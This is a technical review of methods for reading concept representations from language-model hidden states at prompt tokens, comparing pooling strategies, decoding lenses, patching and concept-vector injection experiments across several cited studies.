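Centring doesn't correct for differences in concept length. "The concept of civil disobedience is" has at least six tokens, so the three fixed tokens make up at most 3/6 of its mean, compared with 3/5 for "justice". The difference between the two means therefore includes at least a tenth of the average fixed vector, which reflects token count rather than meaning. A researcher who wants a mixture can avoid this by averaging the concept's own tokens first, then averaging the result with the vector at "is".

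*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* tested averaging over the prompt's tokens on somewhat longer texts. It ran Qwen3-14B on 1,024 captions of Wikipedia images, each placed in the frame "Imagine what it would look like to see: …", and checked whether captions with similar vectors belonged to images that also have similar vectors in DINOv2, an image model. The mean over the prompt did about as well as the best single tokens near the prompt's end.

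Their retrieval and clustering tests gave mixed results. When the researchers averaged over a caption's tokens, the caption's ten nearest neighbours overlapped with its image's ten nearest neighbours by 7.8%, compared with 6.2% when they used only the last token. In the clustering test, the caption clusters matched the image clusters slightly better with the last token. All these vectors came from the final layer. The researchers found that prompt tokens do better in intermediate layers, so the low scores may partly reflect the choice of layer.

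### Asking for one word

The last token is a better place to read if the frame makes the model summarise the text there. *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models* (Jiang et al., 2024) introduced PromptEOL (for "explicit one-word limitation"), which puts a sentence into the frame "This sentence: … means in one word:" and reads the last token. The method needs no training.

The wording matters because it affects what the model has to predict. After "means in one word:", the next token should sum up the sentence, so the model needs the sentence's overall content at that position. Two sentences will therefore tend to have similar final-layer vectors if the same words would summarise both. After "The concept of justice is", the next token doesn't have to be a summary, because the model can continue with "a" or "not" and give the substance in later tokens.

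Some results in *Hierarchical Token Prepending* support this explanation. On seven retrieval collections, where the task is to find the documents relevant to a query, reading the last token of the plain text in Gemma 2 9B averaged 5.7 out of 100. Reading the last token of a one-word frame averaged 27.4. The second score also used token prepending, a change to the model's computation, but on four other collections that change moved the one-word frame's average by less than 2 points. So most of the gain probably comes from the wording, although the two scores may also come from different layers.

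How much a frame improves the last token varies a lot between models. In Gemma 2 9B, the one-word frame scored higher than the mean over the plain text, which averaged 19.8. In Mistral 7B, the frame scored much lower than the mean, at 7.8 against 20.3.

This frame also carries a risk when used for single words. A model asked what "justice" means in one word may output "justice" itself. Its final-layer vector would then mostly reflect how the model stores that word in its vocabulary. If the model outputs "fairness" or "law", the vector is more likely to reflect what the model associates with the concept. A researcher can check for this problem by looking at the most probable next words before using the vectors.

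### Repeating the input

Averaging has a different weakness in decoder-only models, because early tokens can't reflect anything that comes after them. Echo embeddings, from *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer and colleagues, 2025), avoid this by giving the model the text twice and averaging over the second copy, where every token can attend to the whole first copy.

*Hierarchical Token Prepending* shows that the benefit of repetition depends on the second copy being able to attend to the first. On four sentence-similarity datasets, echo embeddings scored 68.0. Blocking attention from the second copy to the first lowered the score to 54.3.

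Repetition takes a lot of compute for long texts. In the retrieval tests, it used about four times as much memory and took roughly three times as long. Token prepending takes less compute. It inserts a placeholder at the start of the text and, between layers, copies the last token's hidden state into it, so that every token can attend to a summary of the whole text. Hierarchical Token Prepending (HTP) splits the text into blocks, by default one per sentence. It copies the hidden state at the end of each block to a placeholder before that block and to another at the start of the text. It then averages over all the tokens.

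The researchers compared three of these methods on Mistral 7B, using their own rewording of the one-word frame. Scores are out of 100, but the measure varies by task.

| Task | Echo, mean | One-word frame, last token | HTP, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 64.5 | 67.9 | 53.6 |
| Classification | 66.1 | 68.1 | 68.4 |
| Clustering | 34.7 | 23.1 | 35.4 |
| Retrieval | 21.1 | 8.2 | 24.8 |

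Sentence similarity is the task closest to comparing concepts, because the texts are short and methods are scored against people's ratings. The one-word frame does best on it, but its lead over echo embeddings comes almost entirely from one of the five datasets, where it scored 63.6 against 46.9. On the other four, both methods average about 69. The methods differ in both their wording and which tokens they read, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from each.

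For a one-token concept such as "justice" in a fixed frame, repetition adds little to the word-token vector, because the only token that "justice" can't attend to is "is", which is the same for every concept. Repetition could help more with "civil disobedience", because "civil" in the second copy can attend to "disobedience" in the first. The mean over the concept's own tokens would then depend less on word order.

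### Why long texts favour averaging

*Hierarchical Token Prepending* also gives a theoretical argument for averaging, which extends the over-squashing bound of Barbero and colleagues. Let $A_{j,i}$ be the share of the influence on position $j$ that the bound assigns to input token $i$ over all the layers, so that the shares for each position sum to 1. In a text of $n$ tokens, the effect of a small change in token $i$ is at most

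$$K A_{n,i} \;\text{ for the last token} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{K}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{j,i} \;\text{ for the mean}$$

where $K$ depends on the network but not on the reading. In a deep network, an early token's share at the last position can shrink almost to nothing. The bound for the mean also counts its share at every other position, so it need not shrink in the same way.

However, averaging doesn't make the vector more sensitive to the text as a whole. Both bounds sum to exactly $K$ over all the input tokens, because the shares for each position sum to 1, so averaging can only redistribute the limit among the tokens. This tends to help tokens with many positions after them, but "justice" has only one position after it in the concept prompt.

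The five-token case is small enough to work out. With no start token, "justice" is token 4, and its bound is $K A_{5,4}$ for the last token and $K(A_{4,4} + A_{5,4})/5$ for the mean. The last token has the higher bound whenever $A_{5,4}$ is more than a quarter of $A_{4,4}$. As a rough example, suppose every position attends equally to all the positions it can see, and attention counts as much in the bound as what the layer leaves in place. After $L$ layers,

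$$\frac{A_{5,4}}{A_{4,4}} = 4\,(1 - 0.96^{L})$$

This passes a quarter at the second layer and reaches about 2.9 after 32 layers, where the last token's bound is almost four times that of the mean. The theoretical case for averaging therefore doesn't apply to a prompt this short. But the calculation can't show that "is" holds more about justice than the mean does, because real attention is not uniform and both bounds are upper limits.

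The retrieval results for long documents fit the theory better. The researchers used four collections and let the models read either 512 or 8,192 tokens. These are the average scores:

| Model and reading | 512 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mean over plain text | 24.3 | 34.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, one-word frame, last token | 22.5 | 18.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, HTP | 25.9 | 35.7 |
| Mistral 7B, mean over plain text | 16.6 | 26.4 |
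| Mistral 7B, one-word frame, last token | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Mistral 7B, HTP | 19.3 | 28.5 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the gap between the plain mean and the one-word frame grew from about 2 points to 16 when the model could read more of each document. The plain mean came close to HTP, so most of HTP's advantage on long documents seems to come from averaging rather than from the copied summaries. Another test used longer sentence-similarity inputs, made by joining sentences with similar ratings. Scores for the last token fell sharply as the inputs grew, while scores for the mean were steadier.

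### Averaging over text that the model writes

A researcher can also let the model explain the concept and average over the explanation's tokens. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle* mainly studies this approach. The researchers had Qwen3-14B write 128 tokens for each caption, which in most experiments were the start of its reasoning before an answer. They measured the match with the image similarities using a version of centred kernel alignment, where 1 is a perfect match.

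The mean over the generated tokens scored 0.41, compared with 0.35 for taking the largest value of each coordinate over the tokens (max pooling), 0.29 for the best single generated position, and 0.18 for the mean over the prompt. The mean also beat single tokens in the other language models tested. In retrieval and clustering, the last of the 128 tokens did worse than the caption's own last token. That isn't surprising, because a text cut off after 128 tokens ends at an arbitrary point, often in the middle of a sentence.

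The choice of layer may explain part of the gap between 0.41 and 0.18. Both means come from the final layer, where generated tokens do well but prompt tokens don't. A fairer comparison would use the best layer for each.

The researchers explain the gain by saying that different generated tokens carry complementary information. Their main control was to shuffle the pairs of images and captions, which removed the benefit, so averaging doesn't raise the score for unrelated data. But a simpler explanation would pass the same test. Suppose each hidden state is the same signal about the caption plus noise that differs from token to token:

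$$h_t = s + e_t, \qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t = s + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t$$

If every token carried the same information plus noise, the mean would still beat any single token because averaging cancels much of the noise. After shuffling, the signal would no longer match the images, so the benefit would vanish. Both effects probably contribute. When the researchers combined texts about different parts of an image, which contain different information, the combination matched the images better than the text about any one part did.

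Whether averaging over tokens helps depends on what the model writes. When Qwen3-14B processed texts written by a smaller model, OLMo3 7B, averaging over more tokens at first improved the match and then made it worse. The researchers suspect the decline came from statements that contradict what Qwen3 knows. For a caption about the Poolbeg power station in Dublin, for example, OLMo3 wrote that the station was in Ontario. Phrases without content can also raise the match. When the researchers inserted "Let me recall what I know" at the start of Qwen3's answers, the match rose sharply at those words, before the model had written anything about the scene.

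A concept vector from this method would differ from the usual one in several ways:

- It takes far more computation, because the model has to produce the text token by token.
- It depends on chance if the program samples the text. The overall score barely changed from one sample to another, but that doesn't show how much the vector for a single item changed.
- It describes a particular text about justice, so it is closer to averaging the word over many sentences than to reading a fixed frame.
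- The researchers caution that such averages probably lie outside the range of hidden states that occur in normal use, so they can't stand in for one when the model continues its text.

Images are also a problematic standard of comparison. The prompt asked the model to imagine a scene, and a longer description would naturally say more about how the scene looks. An abstract concept such as justice has no comparable image. The protein experiment is a closer parallel because its prompt contained only a protein's name and a request for a summary. Combining the beginning, middle and end of the generated text gave a closer match to the similarities between protein structures than any one of the three did, so the benefit isn't limited to visual scenes.

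### What training changes

Some of the strongest results for the last token come from models trained to put a summary there. In *M3DR*, Kolavi and Jain (2025) trained Gemma 3 4B to search for images of documents in many languages by giving a query and its matching document similar vectors. On a standard benchmark, the system scored 49.3 with the last token and 35.9 with mean pooling.

They conclude that models like Gemma store a summary in the final token. The result doesn't show that this holds before a model is trained for search, because that training rewards the model for putting the information used for search into the final token's vector. The same base model scored only 4.5 before this training. A model that has learned to summarise a page in its last token is therefore poor evidence about what the "is" token represents in an ordinary model.

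On another task, training removed most of the difference between using the last token and averaging over tokens. Rastogi (2026), in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, trained Qwen3-0.6B to answer questions about a text by comparing a vector for each question with vectors for its possible answers. The question vector was either the last token's vector or the mean over the question's tokens, and the answer vectors had the same two options. Rastogi trained a version for each of the four combinations. Accuracy ranged from 81.7% to 82.0% on the kinds of data used in training, and from 76.2% to 78.0% on new sources, where using the last token for both questions and answers did best. Each version was trained only once, so chance could account for some of the spread.

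Rastogi also trained versions in which tokens could attend in both directions. In these versions, averaging over the question's tokens beat reading its last token by 5 to 6 points on new sources, although all of them did worse than the causal versions. The last token's small advantage therefore seems to depend on causal attention, which allows only the last token to reflect the whole question.

### Probes on untrained readings

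Other studies leave the language model as it is and train only a probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, probed for truthfulness in answers to questions and for sentiment in reviews. For both concepts, the last token separated the classes better than max pooling in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They didn't compare the last token with the mean in that test. Each label also applied to a whole answer or review, which favours the last token because its representation can draw on all of the text.

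Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, compared reading the last token, averaging over tokens and max pooling on sentences from financial texts. Their probes detected whether a sentence concerned environmental, social or governance matters, with 2,000 labelled sentences for each. The last token worked best for environmental matters (95.1% correct), and max pooling worked best for social matters (92.2%) and governance (86.4%).

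The winning readings may not be better than the others. For governance, the 86.4% came from Llama 3.1 8B, and the reading selected on validation data for the same model reached 86.0%, a difference smaller than the margin of error of about 1.6 points. Probe accuracy is also weak evidence about how the readings would compare in cosine similarity.

### What carries over to five tokens

The table sorts the main results by the conditions that matter most for a concept prompt.

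| Study | Was the model trained for the reading? | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hierarchical Token Prepending* | No | Single sentences | One-word frame with last token best |
| *Hierarchical Token Prepending* | No | Long documents | Mean usually best |
| *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle* | No | Captions in a prompt | No clear winner |
| *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle* | No | 128 generated tokens | Mean best |
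| Kolavi and Jain | Yes | Images of documents | Last token best |
| Rastogi | Yes | Questions and answers in a prompt | Little difference |
| Sadeghi and Becker | No, probe only | Answers and reviews | Last token better than max pooling |
| Hazenoot and colleagues | No, probe only | Single sentences | Depends on the task |

The results for long documents are the least relevant to "The concept of justice is", because "justice" comes right before the last token. The results from trained models don't carry over either, since nobody has trained the model to summarize the prompt at "is". The captions in a prompt are the most similar to the concept frame, and averaging did not clearly help with them. Together with the algebra for a fixed frame, this is a good reason not to average over the whole prompt.

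That leaves the word-token vector and the final-token vector. No study in the table compares them for single words in a fixed frame, but in Ghosh and Jiang's experiment, probes predicted concreteness less well when several tokens separated the noun from the position they read. The word-token vector avoids that distance and doesn't depend on how the frame ends. With the final-token vector, there is no need to pick a token or average when a concept has several, and it can be the better choice if the frame makes the model name or summarise the concept next. Since one run gives both vectors, a researcher can save them at every layer and report whether the conclusions agree.

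Changing the frame slightly to "The concept of justice, in one word, is" would test how much prompting for a summary matters. The new frame still ends in "is", but the next word now has to sum up the concept. If its last-token vectors matched human similarity ratings much better than those from the original frame, the problem with the original would be the kind of continuation it sets up, not the use of the last token.

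## Tests that decode the vector back into words

If the vector at "is" represents justice, we should be able to decode it into the word "justice" or something close to it. Some decoding methods list the words the model is likely to produce. Others prompt the model to name the concept, which is a fairer test here because the word after "is" is usually not the concept's name.

### What the output vocabulary shows at "is"

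At the "is" in "The concept of justice is", the logit lens tends to rank likely next words such as "a" or "not" highest, especially in late layers. "Justice" is an unlikely next word, so its absence from the top of the list doesn't show that the vector lacks information about justice.

A newer method, J-lens, looks further ahead. Gong, Huang and Wang build on it in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) and give its central quantity as

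$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

This matrix describes how a small change in the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects, on average, the last layer at that position and later ones. J-lens multiplies a hidden state by this matrix before ranking the vocabulary, so it can pick up words that the model is ready to use later in the sentence. This makes it better suited than the logit lens to finding "fair" or "legal" at "is". Nobody appears to have published J-lens readings for "The concept of X is".

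Both methods score one token at a time, but most names have several. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for most models, less than 1% of the entries in a multilingual dictionary database were single tokens. The share is surely higher for common English words, but a list of single tokens can never include "civil disobedience". In an example from Gong and colleagues, a prompt implies a black hole without naming it, and J-lens ranks "black" eighth. That token alone doesn't distinguish a black hole from black coffee. Averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve the problem, since "hole black" has the same average.

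### Reading a concept from the words after it

Gong and colleagues get around this with a method called Concept Lens. To build a vector for a concept of any length, they put the concept into a fixed text, the Carrier Prompt. In it, they tell the model to "Remember the following concept in your mind", name the concept, and then state that the capital of France is Paris. They read the hidden states in the sentence about France, which is unrelated to the concept. As with "is" in the concept frame, those hidden states can contain information about the concept only if attention has brought it there.

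The concept's vector is a weighted average over positions in that sentence:

$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t \left(h_t(C) - \mu_t\right)$$

Here $h_t(C)$ is the hidden state at position $t$ when the prompt names concept $C$, and $\mu_t$ is the average hidden state at that position over a set of calibration words. Subtracting $\mu_t$ centres the hidden states separately at each position. A word's J-lens direction is the direction that most favours the word in the J-lens ranking. The weights $\alpha_t$ sum to 1 and are larger at positions where the centred hidden states agree best with the words' J-lens directions. The researchers used 300 calibration words to choose the layer, positions, averages and weights.

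They then tested the method on 500 other words, all single tokens in the five chat models. They forced each word into two tokens, such as "air" and "port", built its vector from the Carrier Prompt, and checked which of the 500 J-lens directions was closest to that vector. For comparison, they did the same with the average of the two fragments' own directions.

| Model | Layer read | Correct word closest, Carrier Prompt | Correct word closest, average of fragments |
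|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 of 32 | 99.0% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43 of 48 | 98.0% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 37 of 40 | 99.2% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 58 of 64 | 99.4% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60 of 80 | 99.8% | 52.4% |

These results are the best evidence so far for the idea behind "The concept of X is". They show that tokens after a concept can hold enough information to identify it, even in late layers and in a sentence on another subject. This information includes more than the fragments' spelling, since the vector for "air" plus "port" matches the direction for "airport".

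These results apply only partly to the concept frame. The Carrier Prompt includes an explicit instruction to keep the concept in mind, which "The concept of justice is" does not. The sentence about France contains an "is", but the recovery rates are for a weighted average over positions, so we can't tell how well the vector at that "is" would do alone. Given J-lens directions for the model, a simple test of the concept frame would be to centre the final-token vectors for several hundred words and count how often each is closest to its own word's direction.

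### Finding a concept that the prompt only implies

The main experiment in Gong and colleagues is harder. It uses 2,400 unfinished sentences, each of which describes a concept without naming it and has to be completed with one of the concept's properties. For example, one sentence describes an object whose gravity traps light and stops before naming the boundary around it. The model has to infer "black hole" to answer "event horizon".

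At each layer across a wide range of middle layers, the model generates up to 25 candidate concepts, guided by the tokens that J-lens ranks highest. Concept Lens then builds a vector for each candidate and compares it with the hidden state being studied. The intended concept counts as found if it ranks in the top ten, among the candidates and the whole vocabulary, at any of those layers. This happened for 36.6% of the sentences on average, and for 54.5% with R-lens, a variant of J-lens designed to work better in early layers.

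Those rates depend on searching many layers. When the researchers read only layer 44 of Qwen3.6 27B, the right concept was among the method's ten outputs for 1.1% of the sentences with J-lens and 2.8% with R-lens. They attribute the low rates to the layer's position, just before the layers where concepts become easy to read in that model. Failing to decode X from "is" at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model holds no information about X there.

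The wording of the sentence also affected the results. The researchers rewrote 1,518 of the sentences in three forms with the same answer. In Gemma 3 12B, the J-lens success rate ranged from 43.0% to 56.3% across the forms, and the form that worked best in Gemma worked worst in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3 14B, the success rate was no higher than 4.2% for any form.

As a causal check, they tried to replace one concept with another while the model processed a sentence. They removed the original concept's direction from the hidden states at the last 12 positions and added the other concept's direction at the last two to four, in several layers. In 15.7% to 59.4% of trials, depending on the model and lens, the answer for the new concept entered the top ten and the original answer dropped out. Random directions did this in at most 1.6% of trials. The random test only added a direction, so it is fairer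 to compare it with adding the new concept without removing the old one, which worked in 6.8% to 54.9% of trials. So directions taken from a sentence about Paris can affect how the model handles the same concepts in other text. Because the edits covered several layers and positions, they don't show that the model relies on the hidden state at any single token.

### Reading just before the concept

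Gong and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one, Template Lens, which also reads last tokens but in a different kind of prompt. For each concept, a researcher collects 200 ordinary sentence openings that the concept's name would naturally complete, none of which mention it. The hidden states at their last tokens are averaged and centred, and the result is then adjusted for the directions in which such hidden states vary anyway:

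$$t(w) = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\left(\mu(w) - \mu\right)$$

Here $\mu(w)$ is the average for concept $w$, $\mu$ is the average over all concepts, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden states, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. At each of these positions, the model is about to name the concept, as it is at the arrow in Xu and colleagues' reverse dictionary.

Template Lens found the intended concept for 21.7% of the sentences on average, mainly because its fixed list of 38,400 concepts contained only 25.7% of the targets. When the researchers made sure that every target was available, it found 67.5% to 80.8%, compared with 80.2% to 98.8% for Concept Lens with J-lens. This comparison still isn't quite equal, because Template Lens had to distinguish the target from tens of thousands of other concepts, and Concept Lens from about 25. The gap was larger in the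 causal test, where Template Lens directions swapped the answers in only 1.4% to 9.8% of trials.

### Regenerating a name from one hidden state

In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tested whether a model could write out a whole name from the hidden state at the name's last token, such as "tower" in "Eiffel tower". They fed this hidden state back into the model as if it were an input token, followed by a trained vector that acts as an instruction to write the name. They trained one vector per layer and left the model unchanged. The names came from news text and had a median length of three tokens.

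The best models, including Phi-2 and Pythia 6.9B, reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly, and middle layers worked best. Phi-2 reproduced at most 9% of random three-token sequences from the same text. The model therefore seems to treat a name as a unit, especially a common one, and the last token doesn't simply store the tokens before it. Success depended more on how often a name appears in a large text collection than on how many tokens it has.

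Many of the wrong outputs were close in meaning to the original. "Rangoon" came back as "Yangon", another name for the same city, and "Roberto Mancini" came back as "Carlo Mazzone", another Italian name. In such cases the hidden state seems to represent the right kind of thing, but not in enough detail to recover the exact words.

When the decoder was also given the original text, Phi-2 reproduced 93% of the names from layer 20, up from 64% without the text. Morand and colleagues conclude that models don't generally store a whole name at its last token, because they can retrieve it from the text when needed. A single vector does have room for a whole name, since the researchers could construct artificial vectors that made the model write almost any name of reasonable length.

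By the same reasoning, the model doesn't need to store both "civil" and "disobedience" in the vector at "is". The main experiment reads the name's own last token, so it doesn't measure how much information about the name reaches the next token. The paper also applies its decoder to other tokens. In "The City of Lights iconic landmark", the decoder produced "Eiffel Tower" from the vector at "landmark" without being given the sentence. This single example doesn't show how often the decoder succeeds.

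### Meaning and spelling in the same vector

Even a vector that clearly identifies a word mixes the word's meaning with other information. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, studied this in Llama 2 7B by testing analogies. If the vectors capture how capitals relate to countries, then Athens minus Greece plus China should give a vector close to the one for Beijing. They put "She travelled to" before each place name and read the hidden state at the last token of the name.

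With raw hidden states, the correct word was the nearest neighbour in 47% of cases. The researchers then transformed the hidden states using attention heads that earlier work had linked to copying the meaning of words. Each head has a value matrix $V$ and an output matrix $O$, whose product determines what the head copies from a position that it attends to. Adding up these products for 80 heads gives a matrix that they call a concept lens:

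$$L = \sum_{\text{80 heads}} O V$$

The transformed vectors gave 80% accuracy, about the same as the model achieved when prompted with five examples. The researchers also built a token lens from heads that copy exact tokens, which helped with analogies about word forms, such as "code" to "coding" and "dance" to "dancing". On their project page, Feucht and colleagues report accuracy of around 80% on these analogies, compared with around 30% for raw hidden states.

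The transformation adds no information about the words. Because $L$ is linear,

$$L a - L b + L b' = L(a - b + b')$$

so the arithmetic is the same as before, and only the way of measuring which word is nearest has changed. The relation between capitals and countries was already in the raw hidden states, but raw distances partly reflected spelling and other irrelevant information. Most of the 4,096 dimensions turned out to be unnecessary, since accuracy held up when the researchers kept only the 256 strongest directions of each lens.

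On three of the grammatical tasks, the specialised lenses did no better than a matrix built from all the attention heads. The nearest neighbour was also chosen only from the words in the same task, which is much easier than choosing from the whole vocabulary.

Without the prefix, accuracy was much lower for currencies and slightly higher for common capitals. Accuracy probably fell for currencies because a word like "real" is hard to recognise as money on its own.

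These vectors come from the word itself. The vector at "is" could contain a different mixture, because it gets information about the word only through attention. If the attention heads mostly copy meaning, the final-token vector might contain less about spelling than the word-token vector. Running the same analogies at both positions would test this.

### Why a decodable vector can have misleading distances

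To name X, a decoder only has to tell it apart from the alternatives. It can do this from a small part of the vector, whereas cosine similarity depends on the whole vector. The Carrier Prompt data can be used to estimate how small that part can be. In a further check on three of the models, Gong and colleagues used R-lens to convert the vectors for the 500 test words to the last layer's format, then matched them against the whole vocabulary. The right word was in the top ten at least 99.6% of the time. Yet the median cosine similarity between a vector and its own word's vocabulary vector was 0.34 to 0.45, depending on the model.

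Suppose each concept's vector, scaled to length 1, consists of a part along its word's vocabulary vector $u_c$ and a remainder $e_c$, also of length 1:

$$p_c = 0.35\,u_c + 0.94\,e_c$$

If the remainders are at right angles to the vocabulary vectors, the cosine between two concepts is

$$\cos(p_c, p_d) \approx 0.12\,\cos(u_c, u_d) + 0.88\,\cos(e_c, e_d)$$

The decoder finds the right word using only the $u$ part, but the $e$ part accounts for 88% of the weight in the similarity. We can't tell from the near-perfect decoding whether the $e$ part is rich in meaning or mostly reflects the prompt or the spelling.

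Morand and colleagues found that changes that make a vector easier to decode can make it worse for studying how entities relate. Averaging the hidden states of all the tokens in a name made the name easier to regenerate than using only the last token's. Passing the hidden state through a trained linear map also helped. But both changes made it harder to get from a landmark's vector to its country's with another linear map. With the unaltered last token, such a map worked for 74% of test cases.

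### What the decoder may add

A decoder could turn the vector at "is" into an accurate paragraph about justice even if the vector contained only the identity of the word. The decoder is usually a language model, which could write the same paragraph from the word "justice" alone. The injectivity result already leads us to expect that the vector contains the word's identity.

A decoder that sees the original text can add even more words that aren't in the vector. Morand and colleagues illustrate their method with a sentence that begins "Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot meet". When the decoder can see this sentence, it produces "Mandelbrot" from the hidden state at "and" in several layers, including the starting embedding. The hidden state at "and" can't depend on a name that comes after it, so the decoder must have taken the name from the sentence. A decoder that sees the prompt "The concept of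 justice is" could likewise copy "justice" from it, whatever the vector contains.

Even without seeing the text, the decoder can use its general knowledge. If it produces "Eiffel Tower" from the hidden state at "landmark", the model may have represented the tower while processing the sentence, or the hidden state may contain only something like "landmark in Paris" and the decoder inferred the rest. Gong and colleagues cite evidence of this kind of problem in Patchscopes, where familiar word associations can override the information in the inserted hidden state.

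In their own experiments, the models proposed the intended concept for 43.0% to 70.6% of the sentences from the text alone, without using the hidden state. In those cases, ranking the candidates by how likely the model was to write them put the intended concept in the top ten 70.6% to 88.1% of the time. Scoring the candidates against the hidden state with R-lens raised this to between 85.1% and 98.3%, although R-lens could use its best layer and the likelihood ranking had only one attempt.

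The most convincing control keeps the decoder and the candidates fixed and changes only the hidden state. When the researchers replaced each hidden state with one from a matching sentence about another concept, the share of targets in the top ten candidates fell from 61.0–88.2% to 1.0–10.9%. A similar test would work for the concept frame, as long as the decoder can't see the prompt. If the decoder still wrote about justice after receiving the vector for mercy, its description would not be coming from the vector.

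One could test whether the vector contains more than a name by comparing the decoded description with what the same model writes when given only the name. Ambiguous words would be especially useful. If the decoder consistently described a riverbank after "By the water, the concept of bank is" and a financial institution after "In economics, the concept of bank is", it would be getting information from the vector that the word "bank" alone doesn't provide.

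## Tests that intervene on the model

Decoders, probes and correlations with human ratings would give the same results if later layers never used the vector at "is". An intervention can rule this out. If copying or adding the vector for justice makes the model write about justice, the model can use the vector as a representation of justice, even if it doesn't normally do so.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that intervenes on the model at the "is" of "The concept of X is". The closest experiments either copy hidden states between translation prompts, or take a vector from the prompt "Tell me about X" and add it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation.

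### Copying a concept into another translation prompt

*Separating Tongue from Thought*, which first appeared as a workshop paper in 2024, studies word translation in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers (numbered 0 to 31). Each prompt gives five translated words as examples, then a new word, and ends with the quotation mark that opens the answer. In a typical pair of prompts, one is for translating the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other is for translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese.

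The researchers copied the hidden state at the final quotation mark from the German–Italian prompt into the French–Chinese one, at one layer at a time. Over 200 pairs of prompts, the most likely answer depended on the layer:

| Layer of the copied hidden state | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| From about 16 | "Book" in Italian |

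The middle row shows that the output language reaches the final token before the concept does. A hidden state copied at layer 14 makes the model answer in Italian but doesn't yet contain the concept "book". The remaining layers attend to the French word for "lemon", which is still in the prompt, so the model answers "limone". From about layer 16, the copied state also contains the concept "book". The researchers think the concept arrives over several layers, roughly 16 to 20.

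Before then, the final token seems to hold little information specific to the prompt. The researchers also copied hidden states from a nonsense version of the template, with random words in random languages, and this did not harm the translation up to layer 11. A vector from those layers would therefore be a poor representation of "lemon", even though it comes from the last token of a correctly processed prompt.

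In another experiment, the researchers replaced the hidden states of the last token of the word to be translated, at a chosen layer and all later ones. When the replacement began at any layer from 0 to 15, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book". Starting later had little effect, because the final token had already received the relevant information from the word.

The patches at the word are better evidence that the model uses a concept than late patches at the final token. A late hidden state at the final token already contains a nearly finished answer, "libro". The hidden states copied at the word came from a prompt that involved only German and Italian, so there was no reason for them to contain a Chinese answer. The later layers had to produce that answer from the information in the word-token vectors.

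The layer numbers may not carry over to "The concept of X is". In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, the layers where the language and the concept arrived overlapped more. The researchers also note that parallel work on factual recall found the opposite order, with the concept first. In "The concept of X is", X comes right before "is", so the information might arrive earlier.

### Averaging over languages

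The researchers then averaged a concept's word-token vectors over five prompts with different pairs of languages and patched in the mean. This made the correct Chinese word more likely than when they patched in a vector from a single prompt. The mean also worked better in every other model they tested this way, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B. If the models had a separate representation of "book" for each language, averaging should have jumbled them.

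Averaging over five prompts in the same pair of languages, each with different example words, brought no such gain. As with averaging over generated tokens, the benefit depends on whether the vectors deviate from the shared concept in different ways. If five languages cause unrelated deviations of equal length, averaging shrinks them by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.2. But if all five prompts contain the same German word, they share its deviation, and averaging does not reduce it. The researchers similarly suggest that some languages may lead the model to a poor version of the concept and that the others outweigh them in the average. Ambiguity may also contribute, since a German word with two senses often has a translation with only one of them.

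They also tested whether the model could use the mean to define the concept, not just name it, by patching the mean into a prompt that asks for a definition. By an automatic measure, the resulting definitions were as similar to dictionary definitions as those the model wrote when it saw the word itself, or slightly more so. It made little difference whether the vectors came from translation prompts or definition prompts.

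As with other decoders, the definition may come from the model's general knowledge rather than from the vector. The words tested were also simple and named things people can picture. The researchers caution that more complex concepts, such as justice, might behave differently.

### Adding a vector from "Tell me about X"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) comes closest to testing final-token vectors for single words. The researchers put each word into "Tell me about X", wrapped the prompt in the model's chat format and read the hidden state at the last token. They then subtracted the average hidden state for 100 baseline words, all common nouns unrelated to the test words. The last token comes just before the reply, so its hidden state prepares the model to start talking about X.

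*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced this kind of test to study whether Anthropic's Claude models can report on their own internal states. The experimenter tells the model that a "thought" may have been injected into its activations, adds a concept vector to them, and asks whether the model detects a thought and what the thought is about.

In the newer study, the researchers added four times the concept vector at layer 37 of 62 in Gemma 3 27B. They tested 500 concepts, 50 of them from Lindsey, with 100 trials each, and used another language model to judge the answers. On average, Gemma reported an injected thought in 38.2% of trials with an injection and in none of the trials without one. Detection rates varied widely between concepts, with 55 concepts at 90% or higher and 63 at zero.

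When Gemma reported a thought, it did not always name the right concept. It did so in 46.9% of detections for concepts that it rarely detected and in 66.1% for those that it detected most often. The researchers also began Gemma's reply with a sentence that claims a detection and breaks off before naming the concept. On a sample of 100 concepts, Gemma completed the sentence correctly 57.7% of the time.

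A final-token vector can therefore contain enough about X for the model to name X in an unrelated conversation. This is encouraging for the concept frame, but naming is an easy test. As the researchers point out, a model will unsurprisingly output "bread" if a "bread" direction is added in a late layer. Consistent with this, completing the sentence worked better when they injected the vector in later layers, while detection worked best in the middle ones.

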